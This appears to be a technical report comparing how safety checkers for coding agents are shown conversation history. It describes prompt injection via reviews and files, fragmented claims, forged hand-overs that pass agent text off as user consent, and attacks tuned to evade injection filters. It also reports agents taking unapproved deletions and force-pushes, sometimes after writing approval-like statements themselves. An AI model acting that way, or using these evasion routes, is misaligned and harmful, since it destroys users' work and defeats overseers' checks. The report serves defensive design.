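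Detecting an alteration didn't always change what the assistant said. In one test, GLM-4.5-Air accepted the false claim in 2.7% of turns with the defence and 2.5% without it. The altered history rarely misled the model even without the defence, so the defence had little to improve. The tests didn't cover checkers that judge approvals, where the effect could be much larger because a single changed branch name can reverse the correct verdict.

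The defence also appeared to slow the conversations. The median delay per turn rose by 12% on one model and 14% on another, missing the researchers' target of less than 5%. But computing the hash takes microseconds, so most of the difference probably came from variation in how quickly the hosted models responded. A designer would need a better-controlled test to measure how much delay the defence adds, but that delay is unlikely to justify leaving a history unprotected.

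### What model providers sign and encrypt

Model providers already use cryptography on one part of the history, the model's private reasoning. Anthropic returns this reasoning to the application in encrypted blocks, which the application sends back on later turns. In 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide described a signature on each block that verified Claude had generated it, but the signature did not protect the surrounding conversation.

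According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's interface now checks that a block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the interface drop the affected blocks and continue. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

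The check is meant to prevent distillation, the use of one model's output to train another without permission. Anthropic found that people were editing earlier turns to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning. The check makes some false histories harder to pass off as real, but it isn't a substitute for a chain of codes. It covers only what came before a reasoning block, so it can't verify the newest message, which may be the approval that matters. If an attacker removes the reasoning blocks along with the turns they want to change, the check has nothing to compare. It also runs when the application calls Claude, so it doesn't automatically protect a separate checker that receives its own copy of the history.

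OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and compacted histories that it returns to applications. This keeps them private but doesn't show that the ordinary messages beside them are unchanged. Developers who want to give their checker an authenticated history still have to add their own authentication codes.

### Why an authentic history can still be unsafe

Authentication proves who supplied a piece of text, but not that the text is true or that a language model can safely read it. Giovanny and colleagues write that "integrity is not truth", because a system can correctly store and sign a false statement.

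Kaya and colleagues found that ordinary websites face this second risk too. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could collect text from the website for the chatbot to use, and they didn't separate the owner's text from customers' reviews and comments. Of 100 randomly chosen shopping sites that used one of the plugins, at least 13 had already given their chatbot text written by customers. Nobody had altered these records. In a simulation, the researchers planted a review meant to make the chatbot promote a competitor. The attack worked least often when the application labelled the review as a tool result, as model providers intend. Even with that label and a strict system prompt, it succeeded in 6% to 9% of attempts.

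Hostile text can also be hard to recognise in any single turn. Giovanny and colleagues split a false claim into fragments that each looked harmless, and none of their checks flagged anything in 120 conversations. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the claim in 20% of turns with three fragments and 34% with ten. A second method, based on forged reasoning, fooled neither of the two models they tested. The results depended on the attack and the model, but checking individual pieces of text didn't help against either attack.

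The codes let a checker reliably identify who wrote each piece of text. A designer can use this information to hide text by untrusted authors from the checker or to decide which text needs cleaning first. Suppose the third party's file contains a claim that the user has approved deleting every old branch. A valid code shows that the claim came from a tool result, so it would not count as approval under a fixed rule that only user messages can grant it. A language model that receives the same file, correctly labelled, may still treat the claim as true and allow version B.

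## Selecting history by who wrote it

A designer who can tell who wrote each part of the history can show the checker only some authors' text. Two widely used coding agents do this, but they leave out different things. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode in March, which hides from the checker everything the assistant wrote to the user and everything its tools returned. OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, released a month later, hides only the assistant's private reasoning.

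### What each checker receives

In auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's prose, the tool results or the short description the assistant attaches to each call. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the current version also leaves out calls that only look something up, such as file searches, and adds CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the assistant.

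Auto-review's reviewer rules only on requests to leave the sandbox. It receives a shortened transcript and the exact request. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though OpenAI reports that it rarely does.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Assistant's private reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, except lookups | Relevant ones |
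| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| When it runs | Most commands, web requests and actions outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |

In OpenAI's early change note *Add guardian approval MVP*, where "guardian" is the reviewer's internal name, the reviewer gets a transcript with a limited amount of recent history and a marker wherever the software has cut something. A second note, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026), covers retries of commands that the sandbox has stopped. The software tells the reviewer the real reason for the stop. Although the design includes the assistant's words elsewhere, it doesn't offer the agent's own justification as the reason for the retry.

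Both products have changed since launch. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, and the auto mode classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the assistant's own model requests. The documentation describes the stripped view only for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, so the stripped view may not apply to those sessions.

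### Why the designers chose different views

Anthropic removes the assistant's messages from the classifier's input so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. An assistant that has overstepped can write a plausible reason for its action, such as that the user implicitly approved it, and this reason may not be a deliberate lie.

The classifier isn't shown tool results because hostile text usually arrives through them. Suppose a file tells the assistant to send the project's passwords to some address, and the assistant tries to. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the command because the user didn't ask for it. A separate program scans tool results and warns the assistant when one looks like an injection. An attack has to get past both that scan and the assistant, then produce a command that looks acceptable to a classifier that hasn't read the attacker's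 text. This should make the assistant and the classifier less likely to fail together.

The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where some details came from. If the assistant cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't distinguish a name the assistant looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection.

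OpenAI's published reasons mostly concern why the reviewer should be separate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. A reviewer with one narrow job doesn't have that pressure. They want it to consider the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. They don't argue separately for showing it the assistant's messages and tool results, but most information about the environment would come from these. Sometimes the user's intent is also clear only from these, as when the user says only "proceed".

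### Experiments with different views

Anthropic compared its chosen view with two others. Adding the assistant's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic attributes this to the longer transcript, which is harder for the classifier to follow and gives the assistant more chances to influence it. Showing only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of their requests.

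This is the most direct evidence about choosing history by author, but it is limited. Anthropic published no figures for the comparison. It also added the assistant's messages and the tool results together, so we don't know which of them made the classifier perform worse. It reported results for the fuller history only on overeager actions, all of which the classifier should block. So we can't tell how many wrong blocks the fuller history would have prevented, such as blocking a deletion the user had approved with "proceed".

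Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran a similar comparison and did publish figures. They built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, but with a tool that did only what it should. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the checker in every test, and in half of them it also received a record of what the command had done in a trial run.

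| What the checker received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and record of effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and record of effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the record, the dialogue reduced harm but made the checker block more of the twins. The checker seems to have become more suspicious in general, and more dialogue could do little else when the danger was in the tool's code. With the record, the dialogue may have made things slightly worse, since eight dangerous tasks ended in harm with it and one without it. None of these tasks depended on whether the user had approved something, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the assistant's messages help with approvals.

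A test of a view has to count the lawful requests a checker wrongly blocks as well as the forbidden ones it misses. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends that designers list lawful requests in advance, such as routine refunds, and reject any new version of a checker that stops allowing them. One reviewer in its tests, built on Qwen3.5-27B, blocked every forbidden effect but also refused lawful requests in every repeat of the experiment. Anthropic's variant with only tool calls also blocked actions it should have allowed.

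### How much 52 cases can tell us

Auto mode's quick filter and its slower second stage receive the same view, and only the final instruction differs. The second stage reviews only what the filter flags, so it can undo a wrong block but can't catch anything the filter missed.

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
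| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reversed about 95% of the filter's wrong blocks. It also caused the extra misses by releasing about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly stopped.

The 17% corresponds to nine misses out of 52. We can estimate the uncertainty with the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions in small samples. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

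(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the classifier might miss as few as one such action in eleven or as many as almost one in three. The other two rates for the full system are much more precise, with intervals of 0.3% to 0.5% for the wrong blocks and 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic leaks. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.

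The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the 52 cases weren't chosen at random. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also measured these rates on the older classifier model.

### When the checker reads too much into an approval

When the classifier misjudged consent in Anthropic's test, it had typically found something in the user's messages that looked like permission and hadn't checked how far the permission went. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes. That doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's existing history on the server. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the next action too.

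One way to put this is to write G for the set of effects the user agreed to and E for the effects of the command. The user has authorised the command only if E lies entirely within G:

E ⊆ G

The classifier mistakenly accepts a command because E and G are related or partly overlap. In version B of the repository example, G contains three branches, and E contains those three plus every other old branch. Because of this overlap, a checker that looks for evidence of consent will find some.

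Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Nevertheless, under its current documentation, a user can clear a blocked action only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. An approval normally covers one action, but a limit such as "don't push" stays in force until the user withdraws it, and the assistant can't decide for itself that a condition for lifting it has been met. The classifier rereads these limits from the transcript at every check, so they can be lost when the transcript is compacted. For anything that must hold, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings.

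This matters most when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch on 128 prompts that made the goal clear but left the target, the possible damage or the risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the classifier. The agent often used such edits to get the same result as a command.

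The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random.

This is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used cases that a person had noticed and objected to, while Ji and colleagues chose requests with unclear limits. Most real requests are presumably clearer than theirs. But "tidy the repository" is the kind of request they tested, so the 17% is probably too optimistic for our example.

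### The branch deletion under both views

Nobody seems to have published a test of a case like the branch deletion, so the following is inferred from what each checker receives.

In auto mode, the classifier would receive "tidy the repository", "proceed" and the deletion command, but not the assistant's question, so it could not determine what the user had agreed to. If it applies Anthropic's standard strictly, it blocks both versions, because the user never named a branch. If it interprets "proceed" broadly, it allows both.

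Auto-review's reviewer would have the three names and the user's reply, which is enough to allow A and block B. It would also have everything else the assistant wrote. Suppose that after the user's reply, the assistant adds that the go-ahead also covers the other stale branches, since the user wanted a tidy repository. The assistant may honestly believe this, but the reviewer is supposed to check that very claim. The transcript could also include the third party's file, as a relevant tool result.

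| Checker | Version A (three branches) | Version B (every old branch) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, strict reading | Wrongly blocks | Rightly blocks |
| Auto mode, generous reading | Rightly allows | Wrongly allows |
| Auto-review, careful reading | Rightly allows | Rightly blocks |
| Auto-review, swayed by the assistant | Rightly allows | Wrongly allows |

Which view is better depends on how often each reading occurs and how harmful the mistakes are. A strict auto mode makes the less harmful mistake here, because the user gets a notification and can approve the action or write "delete `login-fix`, `march-demo` and `css-test`", which puts the missing names into a message that the classifier receives. Auto-review can get both versions right without interrupting the user, but only if the reviewer compares the command with the proposal and ignores the assistant's later interpretation of the proposal.

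Auto-review can also only catch the deletion if it runs. If the branches are on a shared server, deleting them needs network access, which the default sandbox doesn't allow, so the agent would have to ask for approval. A deletion that the sandbox permits would go ahead without review.

A compromise would be to add only the assistant message the user was answering. This would restore the three names and keep out the later interpretation, but it would still let in one passage of the assistant's prose.

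### Facts that the software supplies

A checker needs some facts about the state of the computer, which the software can find without relying on the user or the assistant. Anthropic has added several such facts to auto mode since its launch. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code runs `git status` to look for such changes and tells the classifier whether there are any. Before the assistant uploads code, the system also checks whether the destination is public, private or on the user's trusted list, because the destination can determine whether an upload is routine or a leak.

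These additions restore some of the information the classifier lost when Anthropic removed tool results. The risk is probably small, because the assistant doesn't write them and a value such as "public" or "private" leaves no room for an attacker's text.

Some evidence suggests that they help. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for two weeks. Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it the repository's visibility, its git state and rules about handling data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the shared ones, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

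The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic couldn't have adjusted the classifier to fit them. But the facts and the data-handling rules were added together, so the test doesn't show how much the facts contributed. Anthropic also warns that the 7% isn't an estimate for real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Some additions are riskier than a yes-or-no fact. Companies can now write small programs, called hooks, that attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. A hook that copied part of the result into its note would reopen the injection path that Anthropic had closed. CLAUDE.md raises a similar concern in a shared project, because other contributors may be able to edit it.

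Under another new rule, auto mode blocks some sweeping deletions if the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the classifier's view. The assistant can try again with the actual path written out. If a team applied the same idea to branches, the assistant would have to list each branch by name instead of using a search pattern. The checker could then get E from the command, but it would still need the proposal to determine G.

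Wu and colleagues go further with a system called Caper, which produced the records of effects in their experiment. It runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection, records what changed, and shows the checker a summary. If the checker blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In one test, a user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, but the project's own script also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's summary showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper's checker blocked the command.

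When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both checkers ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so 62.7% isn't the rate for the product Anthropic ships. The tests didn't include attackers who knew about Caper and tried to get round it, for example with a tool that does nothing harmful during the trial run.

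### How Auto-review performed

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
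| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions blocked | 90.3% |
| Synthetic injections blocked, three kinds of attack | 99.3% |
| Synthetic injections blocked, all kinds | 90.2% |

The 99.1% comes from real requests that users had approved. If all of those approvals were sound, the reviewer's false-positive rate was 0.9%. It may have been lower, because people approve some things they shouldn't. Denials made up only 0.07% of all actions, including those that never needed review. Comparing the 0.9% with auto mode's 0.4% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's checker is the less intrusive of the two.

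The recall figures aren't comparable either. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic cases, and auto mode missed 17% in Anthropic's real ones. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases, so we can't calculate a confidence interval for its figure.

For the repository example, the 90.2% is more relevant than the 99.3% because it also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. The 99.3% covers only attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it didn't consider them serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right for many deletions, but someone who has lost a month's work on a branch may disagree.

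People and AI systems that tried to break Auto-review found cases where it could be misled into approving commands the user hadn't approved. Its developers are working on these cases, but don't expect a system of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. They also don't offer it as protection against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

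### Why a comparison of the two products doesn't settle the question

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of both products available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, a successful attack would have harmed the user irreversibly in real life, for example by stealing data or money.

| Assistant | Attacks that succeeded without a checker | With its own checker |
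|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each of three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without any checker, so auto mode had few left to stop. Its 0%, against 5.83% for Auto-review, is therefore weak evidence that the narrower view is better. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and it reduced successful attacks by about 69%. If anything, the table contains more evidence that Auto-review works than that auto mode does.

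The products also differed in almost everything else, including their assistants, their checker models and the points at which their checkers ran. Auto mode also scans tool results for injections, which is unrelated to what its classifier is shown. To measure the effect of what a checker is shown, a tester would have to change only which parts of the history it received and keep the assistant, the checker model and the attacks the same.

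The true success rate could also be above zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, a rate of up to about 0.4% would be compatible with no successes. But the ten runs of each scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, there would in effect be only 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%.

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results. There seem to be no newer figures for either product on these scenarios.

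### When one agent hands work to another

Choosing text by author works only if the author labels stay correct when one agent hands work to another. A subagent has its own transcript, and in Claude Code the main agent's instruction appears there as the user's message. A checker that trusts user messages would then treat anything the main agent asked for as authorised by the user.

Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at three points. It checks the task before the subagent starts, while the instruction is still recognisably the main agent's own choice. It checks the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the work and the final report, in case something the subagent read has misdirected it. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report, but with a warning at the top. Claude Code now also reviews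 messages that agents send each other before delivering them.

In the repository example, suppose the main agent tells a subagent to delete every old branch. The first check is the best chance to stop this, because the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote. But it still has "proceed" without the list of three branches. If the instruction gets through, the subagent's transcript will contain what looks like an explicit user request for version B.

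These checks don't fully solve the problem. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) found that hand-overs could make an agent's text pass for the user's approval in all three products it tested with automatic review, including Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic has already fixed a similar fault in Claude Code, which used to treat messages from scheduled tasks as the user's own. The same fix would work for hand-overs. The software would record who wrote each passage and keep that label through every hand-over, so that a subagent's checker could distinguish the main agent's instructions from the user's consent.

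## Summarising, rewriting or filtering the history first

Selecting history by author keeps or drops whole passages, so in the repository example it either hides the assistant's proposal from the checker or exposes the checker to everything else the assistant wrote. A designer can instead edit the text before the checker reads it, for example by replacing "proceed" with the request it stands for, or by deleting a planted instruction from a file and keeping the rest.

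Researchers and companies have tried four kinds of change, mostly to help assistants.

| Change | Input | Output | Tested on a checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The conversation and the latest message | One request that makes sense alone | Only a simple version that lists the user's messages |
| Summarising | Assistant messages, tool results or the whole history | A shorter account, or a label for each event | Short tool reports, yes; summaries of whole conversations, no |
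| Removing instructions | Text by outsiders | The same text without suspected injections | No |
| Marking as quoted text | The transcript | The same transcript with labels, in one message | Yes, by one company |

### Rewriting the latest message as a complete request

Designers of conversational search faced a similar problem years ago. If a user who has been asking about a film types "who directed it?", a search engine can't tell what "it" refers to, so a rewriting model first puts in the film's name. *Building Open-Retrieval Conversational Question Answering Systems by Generating Synthetic Data* (2025) credits a 2019 paper by Elgohary and colleagues with treating this rewriting as a separate task. *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* (2025) explains that an existing search engine can handle the completed query without retraining, and a stateless checker could benefit in the same way.

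Recent systems often prompt a general language model to rewrite the query. *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (2026) uses a prompt with five examples to get a more complete version of the last statement. Another system, CHIQ, first cleans up the history by resolving ambiguous questions, detecting changes of topic and summarising, then rewrites the query.

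In the repository example, the rewriter would receive "tidy the repository", the assistant's question about three branches, and "proceed". It would connect "proceed" to the question, copy the names and output "Delete the branches `login-fix`, `march-demo` and `css-test`." The checker could then allow version A and block version B without reading the third party's file.

But the rewriter might instead connect "proceed" to the original request and output "Tidy the repository by deleting its old branches", which would approve version B. The checker could not detect that the user had typed only one word.

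Some rewriters also follow rules that make sense for an assistant but not for a checker. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes a model that turns a transcript into one complete request in the user's voice. Under its example rules, the rewriter removes "partial confirmations", which may be the only evidence of what the user approved. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), the assistant sees only the rewritten version, and the rewriter's prompt forbids it to suggest asking the user for clarification. A checker should escalate when it's unclear what a user's "proceed" refers to, so its rewriter would need to be able to answer "unclear".

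These systems were built to improve search results or replies, not to judge consent. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tested a much simpler conversion on checkers. A program copies the user's messages into a single list and discards the assistant's replies. Kim trained three guard models on such lists and compared them with the same models trained on full conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations the models caught in a test set of 2,037 samples.

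| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |

The lists were about 94% shorter, but only Qwen3Guard improved, and only with bullets. When Kim used numbers instead, Qwen3Guard caught barely a third of the unsafe conversations. It probably hasn't learned to read the lists reliably if its results depend this much on formatting. Kim also gave no false-positive rates for this test, so Qwen3Guard may have improved partly by flagging more conversations overall, including safe ones. The program also discards the assistant's replies, so "proceed" would appear in the list with nothing to explain it.

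### Summarising the assistant's messages and tool results

The shortest kind of summary is a label that records an event. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service calls, uses such labels in a guard model that reads the whole call at every turn. In *Inside Conversation Defense*, Luque Pérez (2026) gives the example of "SSN verification tool called", which replaces the full output of a tool that checks a caller's Social Security number. By Parloa's own figures, the labels cut token count by about 40% and median delay by about 50%. Luque Pérez adds that attackers can use raw tool output as a template for fake results, while a short label leaves them little to copy.

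A label can also leave out the fact the verdict depends on. The label in Parloa's example doesn't show whether the caller passed the check. In the repository example, "branch list retrieved" wouldn't help a checker that needed to know which branches the assistant had called old.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) measured how badly such omissions can mislead a checker. In the study, a research assistant for a historical archive searched for documents from 1920. The search tool returned at most 20 documents, and its report began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on incomplete reports like this one, for example that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three checker models then judged whether the tool's report supported each answer. They accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments, but rejected them in all 90 when the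 report included the missing facts.

Better wording hardly helped with a fourth kind of fault, where the report didn't make clear which of two numbering systems an identifier belonged to. The same three checkers each judged 10 false answers of this kind. They accepted the false answer in 18 of 30 judgments with the original wording and 14 of 30 with the better wording.

Jeffries also varied the question. The table shows how often checkers accepted 46 false answers that assistants had really written.

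| Question to the checker | Tool report only | Report plus the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The facts helped much more when the question made them relevant. So even a complete summary may not be enough if the designer asks the checker a vague question, such as whether the action fits the conversation.

Researchers have studied summaries of whole conversations only with assistants, which can often reply well from a short summary. But these summaries tend to lose the kind of instruction that a checker needs. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) extracted 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions, all given by users before the application summarised the history. A language model judged that the next summary had dropped 19% of them, and a second judge put the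 figure at 24.5%.

| Kind of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task and leaves out what it mustn't touch, because it can continue without that information. The losses also add up, because the model writes each summary from the one before. In a separate software task with three rules against cheating, the first summary was missing an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth was missing 1.9, even though the prompt included an explicit request for constraints.

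Shorter summaries are more likely to lose rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that a rule survived 88% of the time in a summary of up to 300 words and 23% of the time in one of up to 15. In the main experiment, seven models never broke a rule while they could see it, but broke one in 30% of cases after the application summarised the history. Restoring the rule's exact text after every summary took about 47 tokens and brought the rate back to zero, though Chen reports that simple versions of this remedy can still fail.

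If a checker reads the same summary as the assistant, both lose any of the user's limits that the summary omits. The application can avoid this by storing the user's original messages and giving them to the checker.

Summaries can also add information. In a case from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asked an agent to reply to a friend with the film titles the friend had requested. The summarising model recorded sending the list as the next step, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The agent couldn't distinguish the summariser's plan from an established fact. This could happen often, since most of the 29 summarising prompts in the paper's survey ask for decisions and next steps. The proposed remedy is to delete any entry that the original history doesn't support.

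An invented plan is especially dangerous if it resembles consent. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an email agent whose user never approved any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before its history was summarised, but it deleted email in 30 of 100 runs afterwards. Reminding the agent of the user's limit reduced this to 13. In some of those 13, the agent had written a statement that resembled approval and then acted on it. A checker that received such a statement in a summary, with no label showing who wrote it, could easily mistake it for the user's approval.

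### How much a summary can lose before it does harm

Summaries that sometimes omit a user's limit can be worse than no history if the checker assumes that each summary includes every limit the user set. Suppose that in each of 1,000 sessions, a user asks the assistant to delete some branches and names others that it must leave alone. The deletion command breaks that limit in 100 of the sessions.

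Suppose a miss does as much harm as C wrong blocks. A checker without history can allow everything, which causes 100 misses, or block everything, which causes 900 wrong blocks. Blocking everything does less harm if C is above 9.

Now give the checker a summary that drops the limit with probability d. If the limit is there, the checker gives the right verdict. If it isn't, the checker allows the command, so the expected cost is 100Cd. When C is above 9, the summary is worse than no history if

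100Cd > 900, or d > 9/C

| Harm of a miss, in wrong blocks (C) | Best cost without history | Summary is worse if it drops the limit more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 (allow everything) | Never |
| 20 | 900 (block everything) | 45% of the time |
| 50 | 900 (block everything) | 18% of the time |
| 100 | 900 (block everything) | 9% of the time |

Salle and colleagues measured a rate of 36.8% for "don't touch" instructions. At that rate, the summary would do more harm than good if a miss were more than about 24 times as bad as a wrong block, which losing a month's work on a branch could easily be.

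If the checker could detect that something was missing, it could block those commands, and the loss would be at most 900d, which is never worse than blocking everything. Whether it can detect the gap depends on what the summary dropped. "The user approved the deletion of three branches" obviously lacks the names, but a summary that omits "leave `march-demo` alone" looks complete.

### Removing planted instructions

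A filter tries to delete injections from outsiders' text and leave the rest. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, start from the observation that an injection works only if a model follows it, and that a model tends to pay more attention to instructions it follows. They therefore let a small model be misled on purpose and look at which words it attended to:

1. The filter gives the text to an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tells it to do anything the text asks. The model generates just one token.
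2. For each token k in the text, the filter reads how much attention the model paid to it. A model has many layers, each with H attention heads. The filter averages over the heads in each layer l and keeps the highest average, s_k = max_l (1/H) Σ_h a_k^(l,h), where a is the attention from one head.
3. It smooths these scores, finds the peaks and joins peaks that are fewer than 10 tokens apart.
4. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score is above a set threshold.
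5. It repeats the process until there is nothing left to delete, up to five times.

This presents an attacker with a trade-off, because wording that is better at making models obey should also attract more attention and so be easier to find.

Geng and colleagues tested the filter on six collections of long documents, with tasks such as answering questions and completing code. They also tried attacks designed with knowledge of the filter. These repeated the injection, padded it, told the filter's model to do nothing, or used wording that a computer search had found to attract little attention.

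| Attacks | Success without the filter | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Six known attacks, six collections | 27% to 100% | 0% to 4% |
| Six attacks aimed at the filter, one collection | 35% to 82% | 0% to 4% |

Each result comes from 100 tasks, so when the measured rate is 4%, the true rate could be nearly 10%. The attacks on the filter also came from its own designers, and outsiders with more time might find better ones. Still, the filter did well compared with competing methods. It took about 1.8 seconds per document and, when there was no attack, deleted less than one token on average.

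Its cuts were less precise during attacks. About 80% of the tokens it deleted belonged to an injection, and it found about 90% of the injected tokens. Losing a few ordinary words rarely matters in a news summary, but doing so lowered code completion scores. Losing a single name could mislead a checker that compares branch names.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model to read the user's task and the outside text, then reproduce the text without the injection. Knowing the task helps the filter keep harmless instructions, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. The attack success rate fell from over 40% to about 2% in their tests. But on Geng and colleagues' longer documents, one strong attack still succeeded up to 30% of the time, and the filter damaged clean text so much that accuracy on one retrieval task fell from 100%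 to 33%. Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks with computer-optimised wording, and acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break every existing defence.

A third filter, Rennervate, reads the attention inside the assistant's model while it answers. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rennervate beat 15 other defences on five models. It needs access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it with another company's closed model.

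All three papers tested assistants, and a checker adds two difficulties. First, an attacker can mislead a checker without giving it an instruction. If the third party's file contains the sentence "the user has approved deleting every old branch", a filter that looks for instructions may well leave it in, because the sentence doesn't tell the model to do anything. Second, the user's own messages are mostly instructions, so running PISanitizer on the whole conversation might delete "wait, keep `march-demo`". The filter should therefore process only text from outsiders, which means the application has to track who wrote each message or file.

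### Marking the history as quoted text

A designer can keep the whole history and mark it as material to judge rather than instructions to follow. The application can put delimiters (markers for the start and end) around outside text, encode that text in another alphabet, or turn the whole transcript into a single labelled document. An ordinary program can do all of this without a language model.

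Markers alone are weak protection for assistants. Zhong and colleagues note that delimiters, encoding and paraphrasing all remain vulnerable because the injected instruction is still in the text. Reminding the assistant of its real task after the outside text also leaves the instruction there. When Geng and colleagues tried this, one strong attack still succeeded 42% to 98% of the time.

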